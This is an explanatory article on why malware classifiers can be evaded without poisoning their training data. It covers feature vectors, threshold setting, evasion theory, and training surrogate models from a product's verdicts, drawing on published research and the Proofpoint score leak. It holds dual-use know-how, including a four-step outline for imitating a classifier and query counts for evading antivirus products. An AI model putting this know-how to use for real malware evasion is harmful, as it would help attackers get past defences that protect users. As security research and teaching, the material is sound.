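# Why malware classifiers can be evaded without poisoning their training data

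## How does a trained model decide whether a program is malicious?

A malware classifier is a trained model that takes a program and returns a score or a verdict of malicious or benign. Antivirus products use such models to judge files that no analyst has looked at yet. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, traces classifiers for Windows programs back to at least 2001, when Schultz and co-authors trained simple learning algorithms on the headers, text and byte sequences of executable files.

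Any model that learns from examples makes mistakes, and an attacker can try to cause one on purpose. One way is data poisoning, which means tampering with the training data so that the model learns the wrong patterns. The other is an evasion attack, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and changes the malicious file until the trained model misjudges it. Following one file through the whole process shows how a change to the file can change the verdict.

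### From file to verdict

Suppose a user downloads a Windows program. It comes in the Portable Executable format, a fixed layout that tells the operating system how to load it. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 malware classifiers, describes the main parts: an old header kept for compatibility, newer headers with the program's metadata, a table of where everything is, and the sections, which hold the compiled code, resources and starting values. The security product first parses the file, which means it uses this layout to pick out the parts.

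It then turns the parts into a feature vector, a list of numbers that serves as the model's only input. The best-documented example is EMBER, a public dataset and feature format that dates from 2018. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced its third version, which reduces a program to 2,568 numbers. Some describe the raw contents: how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes look, and whether any of 76 strings or string patterns appear. Others record header fields, the sizes of sections, the functions the program imports, and details of its digital signature, such as the number of certificates and whether the signer issued its own. Another 88 features record errors and warnings from parsing, since many malicious files do not parse cleanly.

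Next comes the score. Joyce and colleagues used gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers (does the file have more than so many sections? is the certificate self-signed?), and each path through it ends in a small positive or negative value. Training adds the trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. This classifier went through 500 rounds, with 64 leaves to a tree. If φ(x) is the feature vector of file x and T₁ to T₅₀₀ are the trees, the score is

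s(x) = σ( T₁(φ(x)) + T₂(φ(x)) + … + T₅₀₀(φ(x)) ),

where σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The product compares s(x) with a threshold t. At or above t the verdict is malicious; below it, benign.

A high score means that the program's numbers resemble those of the training files labelled "malicious", not that anything has established what the program does. Joyce and colleagues took their labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus products. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and benign if none did on a rescan 30 or more days after its first appearance. They discarded the rest as ambiguous. Their model therefore learned to predict how antivirus products would eventually classify a file.

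Some classifiers use deep neural networks to learn their own features from a file's raw bytes instead of using hand-made ones. This approach advanced image recognition but has worked less well for malware detection. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte and colleagues trained all their models on the same data, then tested them on new files, on files collected five years later, and under attack. Models built on engineered features did better on almost every measure, while most of the deep networks did well only right after deployment.

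### Reading the file or running it

Everything described so far is static analysis, which means judging a program from its file contents without running it. Dynamic analysis instead runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records which operating-system functions the program calls, which files it touches and where it connects.

Running a program in a sandbox (dynamic analysis) can reveal behaviour that inspecting its file (static analysis) misses. *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* (2025) points out that obfuscation can hide malicious behaviour from any inspection of the file. A program may download its harmful part later, or unpack it only in memory. But in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) note that malware can detect a sandbox and do nothing, that a single run follows only one path through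 the program, and that the sandbox has to stop after a while. They also note that dynamic analysis alone often performs worse than static analysis.

The methods also differ in speed. The same paper estimates that a signature check takes hundredths of a second, a static model fractions of a second, and a sandbox run often several seconds. Language models that read code are slower still, at least for now. Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* mentions a demonstration in which a set of AI agents spent 46 minutes on one sample. A product that must clear every download quickly will rely on static analysis for most files.

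Commercial products therefore use several methods together. Vendors keep the details secret, so outsiders can only partly infer the design, but Ponte and colleagues reconstruct a typical sequence. The product first checks a file for signatures, which are byte patterns that analysts have taken from known malware, and a match means an immediate malicious verdict. Public documentation confirms that Apple's built-in macOS antivirus, Bitdefender, Microsoft Defender and CrowdStrike's agent all use signatures. The product also checks allowlists of known benign files to prevent false alarms. Files that match neither go to the static model, and files that the static model cannot settle go on to behavioural analysis, either locally or in the cloud. Products can also look a file up on the vendor's servers and monitor programs as they run on the user's machine. An attacker who fools the static model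 may still be caught by one of the other checks.

### Why vendors wanted learned models

A signature matches malware that somebody has already analysed. If a malware author changes the bytes that the signature describes, the match fails, and an analyst has to analyse the new version and write another signature. Learned models reduce this problem. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, give the usual reason for preferring them, which is that they generalise better than signatures and can catch patterns that nobody has seen before. Scaling them up also takes more hardware rather than more skilled analysts.

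EMBER2024 gives an idea of how well a trained classifier generalises. Joyce and colleagues trained on files from 52 consecutive weeks and tested on files that first appeared in the following 12 weeks. At a false positive rate of 1% (the share of benign programs wrongly flagged as malicious), the classifier caught 94.48% of the malware, more than could be expected from a list of signatures frozen on the last day of training.

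The classifier detects some kinds of malware better than others. Most new malware consists of variants of existing families, and the classifier did worse when the researchers kept only malware from 75 families absent from the training data. It did much worse on a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal had initially missed. On a summary measure where 1 means that all the malware ranks above all the benign files, it scored 0.997 on the whole test set, 0.899 on the new families and 0.572 on the challenge set. Part of that fall occurs because the measure drops when malware is rare, and in both special sets a few thousand malicious files were tested alongside 303,000 benign ones. But the new-family set is the smaller of the two and the classifier still scored far higher on it, so the challenge files are harder to detect, and by more than novelty alone would explain.

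### On the user's machine or on the vendor's servers

A vendor can ship the model to the user's machine or keep it on its own servers. An on-device model returns results quickly, works offline and doesn't require users to upload private files. It also has to run on ordinary laptops without graphics processors, which is why *EXE-Bench* counts prediction time in its ranking. Small models are feasible. *Delphi Scanner* (Brahimi, Cohadon and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.53 MB classifier that works from the Windows functions a program imports and reached 95.35% accuracy on a collection of more than 190,000 files.

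A server-side model can be much larger than one on the customer's device, and the vendor can replace it without sending an update to every customer. However, it depends on a network connection, and some customers may object to sending their data away. Many products use both kinds of model. Microsoft's Smart App Control uses a cloud prediction when deciding whether a Windows program may start.

An attacker who installs a product with an on-device model receives the model itself, while a server-side model gives out only its answers. Those answers are still useful to an attacker. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) described this risk early on for intrusion detection, where a model sorts network traffic into normal and hostile. Training one classifier on data pooled from many users lets the system adapt to new threats faster, but an adversary with access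 to the shared classifier can check in private that an input will pass, and the input will then pass wherever that same classifier is in use.

### Where the threshold goes

The score ranks files from least to most suspicious. Somebody still has to choose t, and false alarms largely dictate the choice.

A product that scans one million benign files raises 1,000 false alarms at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 10,000 at the 1% rate common in research papers. Each false alarm may block a program that someone needs for work. Ponte and colleagues mention that false alarms also cause vendors financial and reputational damage. Because malware is rare on most machines, false alarms can greatly outnumber real ones. If the product also scanned 100 malicious files and caught every one, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. Users who see that will start to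 ignore alarms or turn the product off.

So vendors first choose the highest false positive rate they will accept. They then run the model on benign files it was not trained on and set t to the lowest value that keeps the share of those files scoring t or more within that limit. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) repeats the standard advice to set deployment thresholds this way, on separate validation data and at a very low false positive rate. Joyce and colleagues say that many detection tasks require a rate below 0.1%, which is at least ten times stricter than the rate at which their own classifier caught 94.48% of malware.

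Raising the threshold t reduces false alarms, but it also lets through every malicious file that scored between the old threshold and the new one. Vendors accept this because blocking doubtful files would also block too many benign ones. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of whether a classifier is usable, since it combines missed malware and false alarms. If a classifier with 95.35% accuracy had the same error rate on malicious and benign files, a million benign files would produce about 46,500 false alarms, and no vendor could ship it without raising the threshold.

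The vendor has good reasons to set t high, which helps an attacker. A malicious file only has to score below t to pass, so it does not have to look like a typical benign program.

A product with a sandbox behind its static model can ease the choice of a cutoff by using two. Files below the lower cutoff pass as benign, files above the upper one count as malicious, and those in between go to the sandbox, so only uncertain files get the slower analysis. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may try to keep their files under the lower cutoff, where they get no further analysis.

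### Attacks before and after training

The distinction between tampering with a model's training and fooling the finished model goes back at least to a 2006 paper on intrusion detection by Barreno and colleagues. They called attacks "causative" if they alter training by influencing the training data, and "exploratory" if they leave training alone and instead probe the model or analyse it offline. Exploratory attacks included both searching for an input that the model would wrongly accept and gathering information about the model.

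Current terminology separates those two activities. The 2025 edition of the standard taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a model's life into a training stage, in which the model learns, and a deployment stage, in which it classifies new inputs. The three attacks fit into these stages as follows.

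- **Poisoning** is interference during the training stage. In data poisoning, the adversary controls part of the training data, by inserting samples or modifying them. NIST has a separate term, model poisoning, for tampering with the model or its parameters.
- **Evasion** happens at the deployment stage. The adversary modifies an input, often only slightly, so that the trained model assigns it to a class of the adversary's choosing. For malware that class is "benign".
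- **Model extraction** is an attack that "extracts details of the model architecture and/or parameters". NIST files it under privacy, since what leaks is the owner's secret. Its main example is an attacker who learns about a hosted model by sending it queries, but the definition is wide enough to include lifting the model out of an installed product.

Vassilev and colleagues describe extraction as often "a step toward other attacks". It does not itself make a classifier misjudge anything, but an attacker who knows the model's structure and parameters can mount stronger evasion or poisoning attacks. An experiment by Yang and colleagues illustrates both kinds of attack, although their attacker had no copy of the target. The attacker knew a tenth of the target's training files, trained surrogate models on them (imitations that one can study and attack in private), and used a surrogate to compute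 a single change that would push malware towards a benign verdict. The evasion attack added this change to malware after the target had been trained, while the poisoning attack added it to benign files and got those files into the target's next training set.

Malware keeps evolving, so vendors keep retraining their models, and some of the files that a deployed model scans this month will help train its successor. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the defender also collects recent samples from shared platforms where anyone, including attackers, can upload files. In a backdoor attack, which is a kind of poisoning, the adversary plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into the malware. According to NIST's taxonomy, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training data and test inputs. Evasion requires control over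 only the test input, which a malware author already has because the input is the author's own file.

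## Why can a properly trained classifier be evaded at all?

An evasion attack works if a malicious program has at least one working variant that the model scores as benign. With φ(x) again as the feature vector of file x, s as the model's score and τ as the threshold (t in the previous section), the model flags x when

s(φ(x)) ≥ τ.

Now let T(x) be the set of all programs that behave as x does. It contains x itself and every version of x that differs only in ways that don't affect what happens when the program runs. The attacker succeeds if some program x′ in T(x) has

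s(φ(x′)) < τ.

The training data affect this condition only indirectly, through s. The attacker takes s as given and looks for an x′ that meets the condition, and can search in the same way when the model was trained on honest, correctly labelled files. To rule out evasion for x, the model would have to score every member of T(x) at or above τ, including versions nobody has written yet. Training directly raises the scores of only the members in the training set. The scores of the others depend on the general pattern the model has learned.

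### Why a low-scoring variant usually exists

A classifier learns which properties tend to go with malicious files, but most of those properties don't make a program malicious. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) describes evasion as finding features that the model treats as signs of a benign file but that don't cause a file to be benign, then adding those features to malware. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) mentions an earlier attack which revealed that a PDF classifier's verdict depended heavily on whether the document contained fonts. Presumably most ordinary documents in the training data had fonts and many of the malicious ones did not, but having a font doesn't make a document safe.

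Such a correlation is good enough for prediction as long as nobody exploits it, but malware authors write their files with the classifier in mind. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that nearly all learning methods assume that the process generating the data is independent of the classifier, and that this assumption fails in spam, fraud and intrusion detection. They also argued that methods for coping with gradual change in the data don't solve the problem, because those methods allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier.

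An attacker can also change much of a Windows program file, including most of the old DOS header, without affecting how the program runs, and the format allows extra content that never executes. *Functionality-Preserving Black-Box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that exploits this by copying content from benign programs into malware without altering the instructions that run. The attack searches for additions that minimise the model's score plus a penalty for the amount of content added, because a much larger file might look suspicious on its size alone. The additions change the feature vector even though they do nothing, since features such as byte frequencies and string counts describe the whole file.

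High test accuracy doesn't rule out evasion. Accuracy is an average over files that people wrote for other purposes, while evasion depends on the lowest score anywhere in T(x). Suppose each of 100 variants of one malicious program had an independent 1% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real variants are not independent, because many score about the same as the original, so random changes would probably succeed less often. However, an attacker who uses the model's scores or verdicts to guide the search will do better than random.

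The model is also least reliable where it has had the least data. Biggio, Corona and colleagues explain in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013) that training penalises errors on the training files, so it barely constrains the score in regions of feature space with hardly any files. Some of those regions end up classified as benign by accident, and the paper calls these "blind spots". A test set from the same source as the training set also has almost no files there, so testing won't reveal them.

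### A model small enough to work by hand

A linear classifier gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the features that a file has. In this example, the sum starts at −1, a constant called the bias. Three suspicious features add 2.5, 1.5 and 0.8, and each benign-looking feature adds −0.5. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total z into a probability that the file is malicious. The threshold is a probability of 0.5, which corresponds to z = 0.

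A piece of malware with all three suspicious features and none of the benign-looking ones gets

−1 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 3.8, and σ(3.8) ≈ 0.98.

The model is confident and right. The attacker now leaves the malicious part alone and adds eight benign-looking features:

3.8 − (8 × 0.5) = −0.2, and σ(−0.2) ≈ 0.45.

The file passes even though its three suspicious features still contribute 4.8 to the total and the weights have not changed. At a higher threshold of 0.9, adding four features is enough, because that brings the total to 1.8 and the probability to 0.86.

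In a linear model, a feature changes the score by the same amount in every file. The same eight additions would lower the score of any other malware that lacked them by 4 points, so an attacker can reuse them. In the tree-based classifier from the previous section, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so the search is harder, but the condition for success is the same. Researchers bypassed Cylance's commercial product by adding benign-looking content, as a later section describes.

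The attack in the example works only because some features have negative weights, so adding them lowers the score. Some defenders have therefore built "monotonic" models, in which adding a feature can never lower the score.

### From a feature vector back to a working program

The example changes the numbers directly, but in practice an attacker has to deliver a working program. The set of possible feature vectors is the feature space, and the set of working programs is the problem space. The function φ maps programs to vectors and usually can't be inverted. Many different files can share one vector, and some vectors correspond to no working file. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. It hardly arises with images, where an attacker can set each pixel independently.

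When an attacker modifies a program to get a particular change δ in its feature vector, other features usually change as well. A new function call, for example, needs valid inputs and the library that contains the function. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features and write them as η, so the modified program x′ has

φ(x′) = φ(x) + δ + η.

Suppose that in the toy model the eight additions require a library to which the model gives a weight of +0.6. The total is then 0.4 instead of −0.2, the probability is 0.60, and the model still flags the file. Adding a ninth benign-looking feature lowers the total to −0.1, and the file evades detection, provided that the feature has no side effects of its own. Side effects can also help the attacker, because they can lower the total as well as raise it. However, the attacker generally can't calculate them in advance and has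 to build the program to find out.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four requirements for a realistic attack:

- The attacker must have an automatic way to make the change. Often this means adding material only, because removing some may break the program.
- The modified program must keep the behaviour that the attacker cares about. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so attackers either run a set of tests or stick to changes that are safe by construction.
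- The result should look plausible to a human analyst.
- The change should survive any preprocessing by the defender, such as a tool that strips out unused code.

T(x) reflects only the behaviour requirement. Against a real product, the attacker is limited to members of T(x) that also meet the other three requirements.

The paper proves two theorems about how the spaces relate. An evasive program can exist only if an evasive feature vector exists within the limits that real programs impose on the features. Such a vector guarantees an evasive program if the attacker also knows how to produce every permitted change in the vector exactly and without side effects, which is rarely possible with software. A defender could therefore rule out evasion by proving that no permitted change brings the score below the threshold, but finding an evasive vector shows only that evasion might be possible.

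Early attacks on malware classifiers often modified only feature vectors. Anderson and colleagues describe one such attack, by Grosse and co-authors, on a neural network for Android malware. Grosse and co-authors reported success rates between 50% and 84% but never generated a malicious app. Pierazzi and colleagues add that a defender could undo the attack's changes by checking for permissions that an app requests but never uses.

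Pierazzi and colleagues designed an attack that meets these requirements to test how much difference they make. It transplants working code from benign Android apps into malicious ones, and it only adds code, so the malicious part stays intact. On a dataset of 170,000 apps, the attack evaded both DREBIN, a well-known linear classifier, and a version hardened against evasion by spreading its weights over more features. Generating an evasive app took minutes on average. The experiment generously assumed that the attacker knew everything about the target model.

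*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. The attacker also transplanted code from benign apps, but received only a verdict of malicious or benign from the target. An agent trained by trial and error on a different classifier learned which piece of code to add next and when to submit the result. It reached an average evasion rate of 78.8% against seven Android classifiers. These classifiers are research models rather than full products, but the need to produce a working program has made evasion more laborious without preventing it.

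### What the early papers established

Researchers developed most of the theory of evasion by studying spam filters and PDF files. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) dates the first doubts about the security of machine learning to 2004 and credits two early studies with showing that a few well-chosen changes to an email could deceive linear spam filters.

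Dalvi and colleagues treated the problem as a game. The classifier gains from correct verdicts and loses from mistakes. The adversary gains when a malicious item passes, loses something with each change, and gives up if the changes would lose it more than it would gain. They explicitly assumed that nobody had tampered with the training set. Their filter is naive Bayes, which scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail and adds up the scores, much like the toy model. For this filter, they showed how to compute the set of changes that gets a given message through with the smallest loss to the adversary.

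The test used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The filter originally missed 94 of the spam messages. After the adversary added up to 20 words to each spam message, the filter missed all 481. When the adversary could only swap words for synonyms, the filter missed 408.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that anticipates the attack. For each incoming message, it estimates the probability that an adversary created it by disguising another spam message. In the word-adding test, this filter missed 93 messages, about as many as before the attack, and raised no false alarms. In the synonym test, it missed 164. But the researchers gave the filter the adversary's exact costs and strategy, and the adversary assumed it was facing an ordinary filter. When they let the word-adding game run for many rounds, the two sides never settled. Words that the adversary used heavily became signs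 of spam, so the adversary dropped them. The filter then stopped treating those words as signs of spam, and the adversary started using them again.

It is unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the whole model, so *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) examines what an attacker can do by sending test messages and seeing which get through. It proves that, for linear classifiers with continuous features, the attacker can get as close as desired to the evasive input that compromises their goals least. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so it doesn't grow exponentially as features are added. With yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, the attacker can find an evasive input that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, assuming that all changes are equally undesirable to the attacker.

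They also proved that with yes-or-no features, working out whether a particular feature ever affects the verdict can be computationally intractable. So an attacker who can't fully reconstruct the model may still be able to evade it with little effort. Keeping a model secret therefore protects it less than one might expect, at least if the model is linear and answers unlimited queries.

Lowd and Meek tried their method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attacker could not find a feature to start from. In the remaining runs the attacker always found a version that passed, typically after changing between 10 and 34 words. The median number of test messages ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on how many words the attacker considered, and a mail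 provider might well notice that many. Lowd and Meek say that they designed the method to be easy to analyse, and that an attacker with some knowledge of the subject could use far fewer messages.

Both papers dealt with linear models, which left open whether more complicated ones would be safer. Biggio and colleagues used an attack that works on any model whose score changes smoothly with its input. If x⁰ is the feature vector of the original malware, g is the model's score and d measures how much the attacker has changed, the attack looks for

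x* = the x with the lowest g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

The attack finds x* by gradient descent. At each step it calculates which small change would reduce the score fastest, makes that change, and repeats until the score stops falling or the total change reaches the limit d_max.

The test used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files, with about 100 features that counted how often certain structural keywords occurred. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing them might corrupt the file. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.5%, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. Evading a non-linear one, which used a curved boundary between the classes, took somewhat more.

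Neural networks at first seemed much more robust because their score was almost flat over large regions, which made gradient descent stop early. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the attack that pulled the file towards areas where benign files are common. The search could then continue, and the attack evaded the neural networks far more often. The apparent robustness had come from a weakness in the attack, so the failure of one attack is poor evidence that a model is safe.

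A demonstration with handwritten digits showed that an evasive input need not resemble the class that the model assigns to it. The attack altered an image of a 3 until a classifier labeled it a 7. The result looked only faintly like a 7, but it had become different enough from the 3s that the model had learned. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey that shares authors with the 2013 paper, credits the PDF results with showing for the first time that attackers can evade non-linear malware detectors after training. The experiments established that moving to a non-linear model doesn't remove the problem, but they were small by today's standards and give little indication of how many changes a modern classifier would withstand.

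### Cohen's result is a separate limit

An older argument that malware detection can't be perfect is easy to confuse with evasion. Anderson and colleagues cite Fred Cohen's 1987 work on computer viruses for the fact that static detection is undecidable in general, which means that no procedure can finish and give the right answer for every program.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a perfect virus detector existed. Somebody could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector labels it harmless. If the detector labels it harmless, the program spreads, so it is a virus and the detector is wrong. If the detector labels it a virus, the program does nothing, so it is not a virus and the detector is wrong again.

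This limits signatures, hand-written rules and trained models alike, but it has little to do with why the attacks in this section work. Cohen's result rules out a detector that makes no errors on any program, but it doesn't determine which kind of error a detector must make. A detector that blocks every program misses no viruses, but it is useless because it also blocks harmless programs. An attacker also can't use undecidability to work out which changes will get a file through, or how many it will take.

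Evasion also happens where nothing is undecidable. The spam filters classified emails, which don't run, and anyone can check every possible input to the toy model by hand. A classifier that relied on correlated features would be just as easy to evade if Cohen's theorem were false.

### Would more or cleaner data close the gap?

More correctly labelled training files should remove some of the weaknesses that these attacks exploit, including accidental correlations such as the one with fonts, and blind spots. Anderson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error that an attacker can exploit, and better data help with two of them. Modelling error is the difference between the probability that the model gives and the true one, and careful collection and labelling can reduce it a lot. Concept drift means that malicious or benign software has changed since training, and newer data help until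 the software changes again.

The remaining kind, the Bayes error, is the error that even the best possible model would make with the given features. It arises because some malicious and benign programs have the same or nearly the same feature vector. More examples can't separate these programs, though better features can. However, Anderson and colleagues say that in practice the overlap generally never shrinks to zero.

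Suppose 999 in 1,000 programs with a certain feature vector are benign. A perfectly trained model correctly gives that vector a 0.001 probability of being malicious, so any attacker who can build malware with that vector evades the model. If many attackers did this, the proportion would shift and a retrained model would give the vector a higher score, but it would then also start to flag the benign programs that share the vector. Cleaner labels would not help because none of the labels were wrong.

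The experiments are consistent with this explanation, but they don't show how much more training data would help. The filters that Lowd and Meek attacked were trained on half a million hand-labelled messages and used a threshold so strict that they blocked 10% of legitimate mail, yet the attacker still evaded them in most runs. This is good evidence that a large, clean dataset is not enough to prevent evasion. But the filters were linear models, and neither this study nor the one on PDF files varied the size of the target's training set to see whether evasion became harder.

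Updating a classifier on new data can even make it easier to evade. McFadden and colleagues took classifiers they had hardened against evasion and updated them on newer apps, as a vendor would to keep up with drift. Accuracy on ordinary apps recovered, but resistance to evasion fell. The researchers avoided this loss with an updating method designed to preserve resistance. Accuracy and resistance to evasion are separate properties, so a vendor that measures only accuracy may not notice that resistance has fallen.

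Defenders can use data better by adding the attacker's own variants to the training set, correctly labelled as malicious. When Anderson and colleagues retrained a classifier on evasive ransomware, the evasion rate of a new attack fell from 12% to 8%. McFadden and colleagues got a much larger improvement by generating the variants with a stronger attack, but the protection weakened as the attacker gained app modifications that the defender had not used in training.

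## What does an attacker gain from a copy of the model?

An attacker who has a copy of the model can test variants of the malware in private and learn whether one evades the model before the vendor sees any of them. Otherwise, the attacker has to test files on the real product, or build an imitation and hope that it classifies files the same way.

### From the complete model to a bare verdict

At most, an attacker can extract the complete model from an installed product, and the next section describes how researchers took apart Cylance's. The attacker can then compute the exact score of any file, as often as needed. If the score changes smoothly with the features, as it does in a neural network, the attacker can also use gradient descent. That doesn't work on decision trees, because their scores change in jumps, but the attacker can still test any number of variants. However, the attacker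 can't learn from the copy how the product's other checks will treat the file, particularly those that run on the vendor's servers.

Some attackers know only part of the design. Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, divide what an attacker may know into the features, the training data and the learning algorithm. An attacker who knows only the features knows which properties of a file can affect the score, and can train another model on the same features. But the attacker still doesn't know the target's weights, and so can't be sure that a given file will pass.

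An attacker who knows nothing about the model's design may still be able to submit files and get scores back. The attacker can then use the scores to tell whether a change helped, even when the verdict stays the same. Anderson and colleagues describe an attack by Xu and co-authors that used scores to guide a search for variants of malicious PDF files, with a sandbox to check that the variants still worked. Starting from 500 files, the attack found nearly 17,000 evasive variants and reached an evasion rate of 100% against two research classifiers.

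The least a product can return is a verdict with no score. Most single changes don't alter the verdict, so the attacker can't tell whether they helped. Dang and co-authors, whose attack Anderson and colleagues also describe, solved this by counting how many changes it took to flip the verdict and using that count as a score. They also evaded their target PDF classifiers with every test file. Rigaki and Garcia (2022) say in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions* that, as far as they know, antivirus products return only verdicts. Seeing only verdicts is therefore the most realistic case for someone attacking a commercial product from outside.

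These kinds of access can overlap, since an attacker may know the features and also receive verdicts. Researchers also label them inconsistently. Anderson and colleagues call an attack "white-box" even if the attacker sees only scores, while Rigaki and Garcia call the same access "gray-box". Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, reserve "white-box" for full knowledge of the model's internal structure. Two success rates with the same label may therefore come from attackers with very different knowledge.

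### Training an imitation

An attacker who can't take the model can train a surrogate on its answers. In general terms, this takes four steps:

1. The attacker collects malicious and benign programs, ideally similar to those in the target's training data, and sets some aside for testing.
2. The attacker submits some of the remaining programs to the target and records its verdicts. If the target passes a piece of malware, the attacker records "benign", because the aim is to copy the target's mistakes as well.
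3. The attacker computes a feature vector for each program and trains a model to predict the recorded verdicts. If the target's features are secret, a public feature set such as EMBER's has to do.
4. The attacker compares the surrogate with the target on the programs set aside at the start.

If f is the target, f̂ is the surrogate and X is the set of test programs, the detection agreement is

A(f, f̂) = (number of programs x in X for which f(x) = f̂(x)) / (number of programs in X).

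An attacker can use the results of earlier queries to choose later ones. Rigaki and Garcia repeated the second and third steps in rounds. After each round, they used the surrogate to score the files they had not yet submitted, then sent the target the files with the least certain scores. Those files give the most information about where the target's boundary lies. Against research models, this generally worked better than choosing files at random.

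High detection agreement between a copy and the original model can be weak evidence that the copy is a good one. One of the antivirus products that Rigaki and Garcia imitated was right on 99.94% of their test files. Any classifier that was right on 99% of the same files would agree with the product on about 99% of them, even if it had learned nothing specific to that product. The test files are also ordinary programs, but evasion depends on how the two models classify files that an attacker has deliberately altered.

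### Scores that leaked from an email filter

A surrogate is easier to train when the target returns a score and not just a verdict, because a score shows how far a file is from the threshold as well as which side it falls on.

Proofpoint's email filter exposed such scores by accident. It wrote them into email headers, and outsiders could obtain some of those headers. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) released code that used a collection of scored emails to build a copy of the scoring model. They presented the work at the security conference DerbyCon. According to the flaw's later entry in the US government's public vulnerability database, NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an attacker could learn from the copy how to write emails that get better scores, with the goal of delivering malicious ones.

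Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the vulnerability's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company said that the copied engine detects only spam and doesn't help block malware, and that the leaked number was an interim score the product doesn't directly use to block anything. It also said that it updates its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers run a second engine that adapts to each recipient in real time. These are good reasons to doubt that the copy would have helped attackers deliver many malicious emails. But Proofpoint didn't deny that outsiders could copy the scoring model, and it told customers how to stop the headers from leaking.

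### Why an attack on the surrogate also works on the target

A surrogate helps with evasion only if the files that fool it also fool the target. Šrndić and Laskov say this transfer happens because many learning methods rely on the same general statistical properties of the data. For example, a linear model and a set of decision trees would probably both learn the link between fonts and benign PDFs, so adding fonts would lower both models' scores. However, the attacker's data have to resemble the target's training data, or the surrogate will learn different correlations.

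The toy model from the previous section shows how transfer can fail by a small margin. The malware there started with a total of 3.8, each benign-looking addition took off 0.5, and the file passed once the total fell below 0. Suppose that a surrogate starts from the same total but takes off 0.6 for each addition. On the surrogate, seven additions are enough, because

3.8 − (7 × 0.6) = −0.4.

On the target, the same seven additions leave the total at

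3.8 − (7 × 0.5) = 0.3,

so the target flags the file. With an eighth addition, the file passes both. An attacker who stops as soon as the surrogate gives way therefore risks failing on the target.

Rigaki and Garcia saw something similar with real antivirus products. One of their attacks first finds a variant that evades the surrogate and then undoes as many of the changes as it can. The products detected the resulting files more often than the variants that kept all their changes.

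Šrndić and Laskov tested transfer on PDFrate, an online service that scored PDF files. Its model was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and a file's score was the share of trees that classified it as malicious. PDFrate's developers had published descriptions of 135 of its 202 features. The researchers could modify 68 of them, but could only increase the values of about half of those. They started from 100 malicious files that were already in PDFrate's training data, which should have made evasion harder. They prepared all the attacks offline and submitted only the finished files.

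In the hardest version of the test, the attackers knew only the features PDFrate used. They collected about 10,000 PDFs of their own and trained a support vector machine, which works quite differently from PDFrate's random forest. They then used gradient descent to alter the malicious files so that this surrogate would classify them as benign. All but three of the files had originally scored 100% on PDFrate. After the attack, the median score was about a third, even though the surrogate correctly classified only 61% of PDFrate's own training files.

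More knowledge lowered the scores only a little further. With the real training data and algorithm, a simpler attack that imitated the features of benign files reached a median of 28%. The main benefit of a more faithful copy was that the attackers could predict their files' scores much more accurately. When they ran the same attack with their own data, their local random forest predicted a median score of about 18%, but PDFrate returned 37%. With the real training data, the local model predicted 29%, close to the actual 28%.

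PDFrate was an easier target than most because it was a research system with well-documented features, and its operators didn't retrain it periodically. Šrndić and Laskov also left out attackers who don't know the features, because they knew of no technique for that case.

### What private testing saves

Every query to a real product takes time and may alert the vendor. Rigaki and Garcia (2023) point out in *The Power of MEME* that making fewer queries also reveals less about the attacker's technique. Because vendors keep updating their products, a slow attack may be out of date before it is finished.

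With a copy of the model, an attacker can send fewer queries to the product. In Rigaki and Garcia's 2022 experiments, one attack made about 210 queries for each malicious file. At that rate, disguising 200 files would take about 42,000 queries. Training a surrogate of the same product took at most 4,000, and the attacker can then reuse the surrogate for any number of files. Rigaki and Garcia also ran their other attack directly against one antivirus product, and stopped it when it had not finished after 24 hours.

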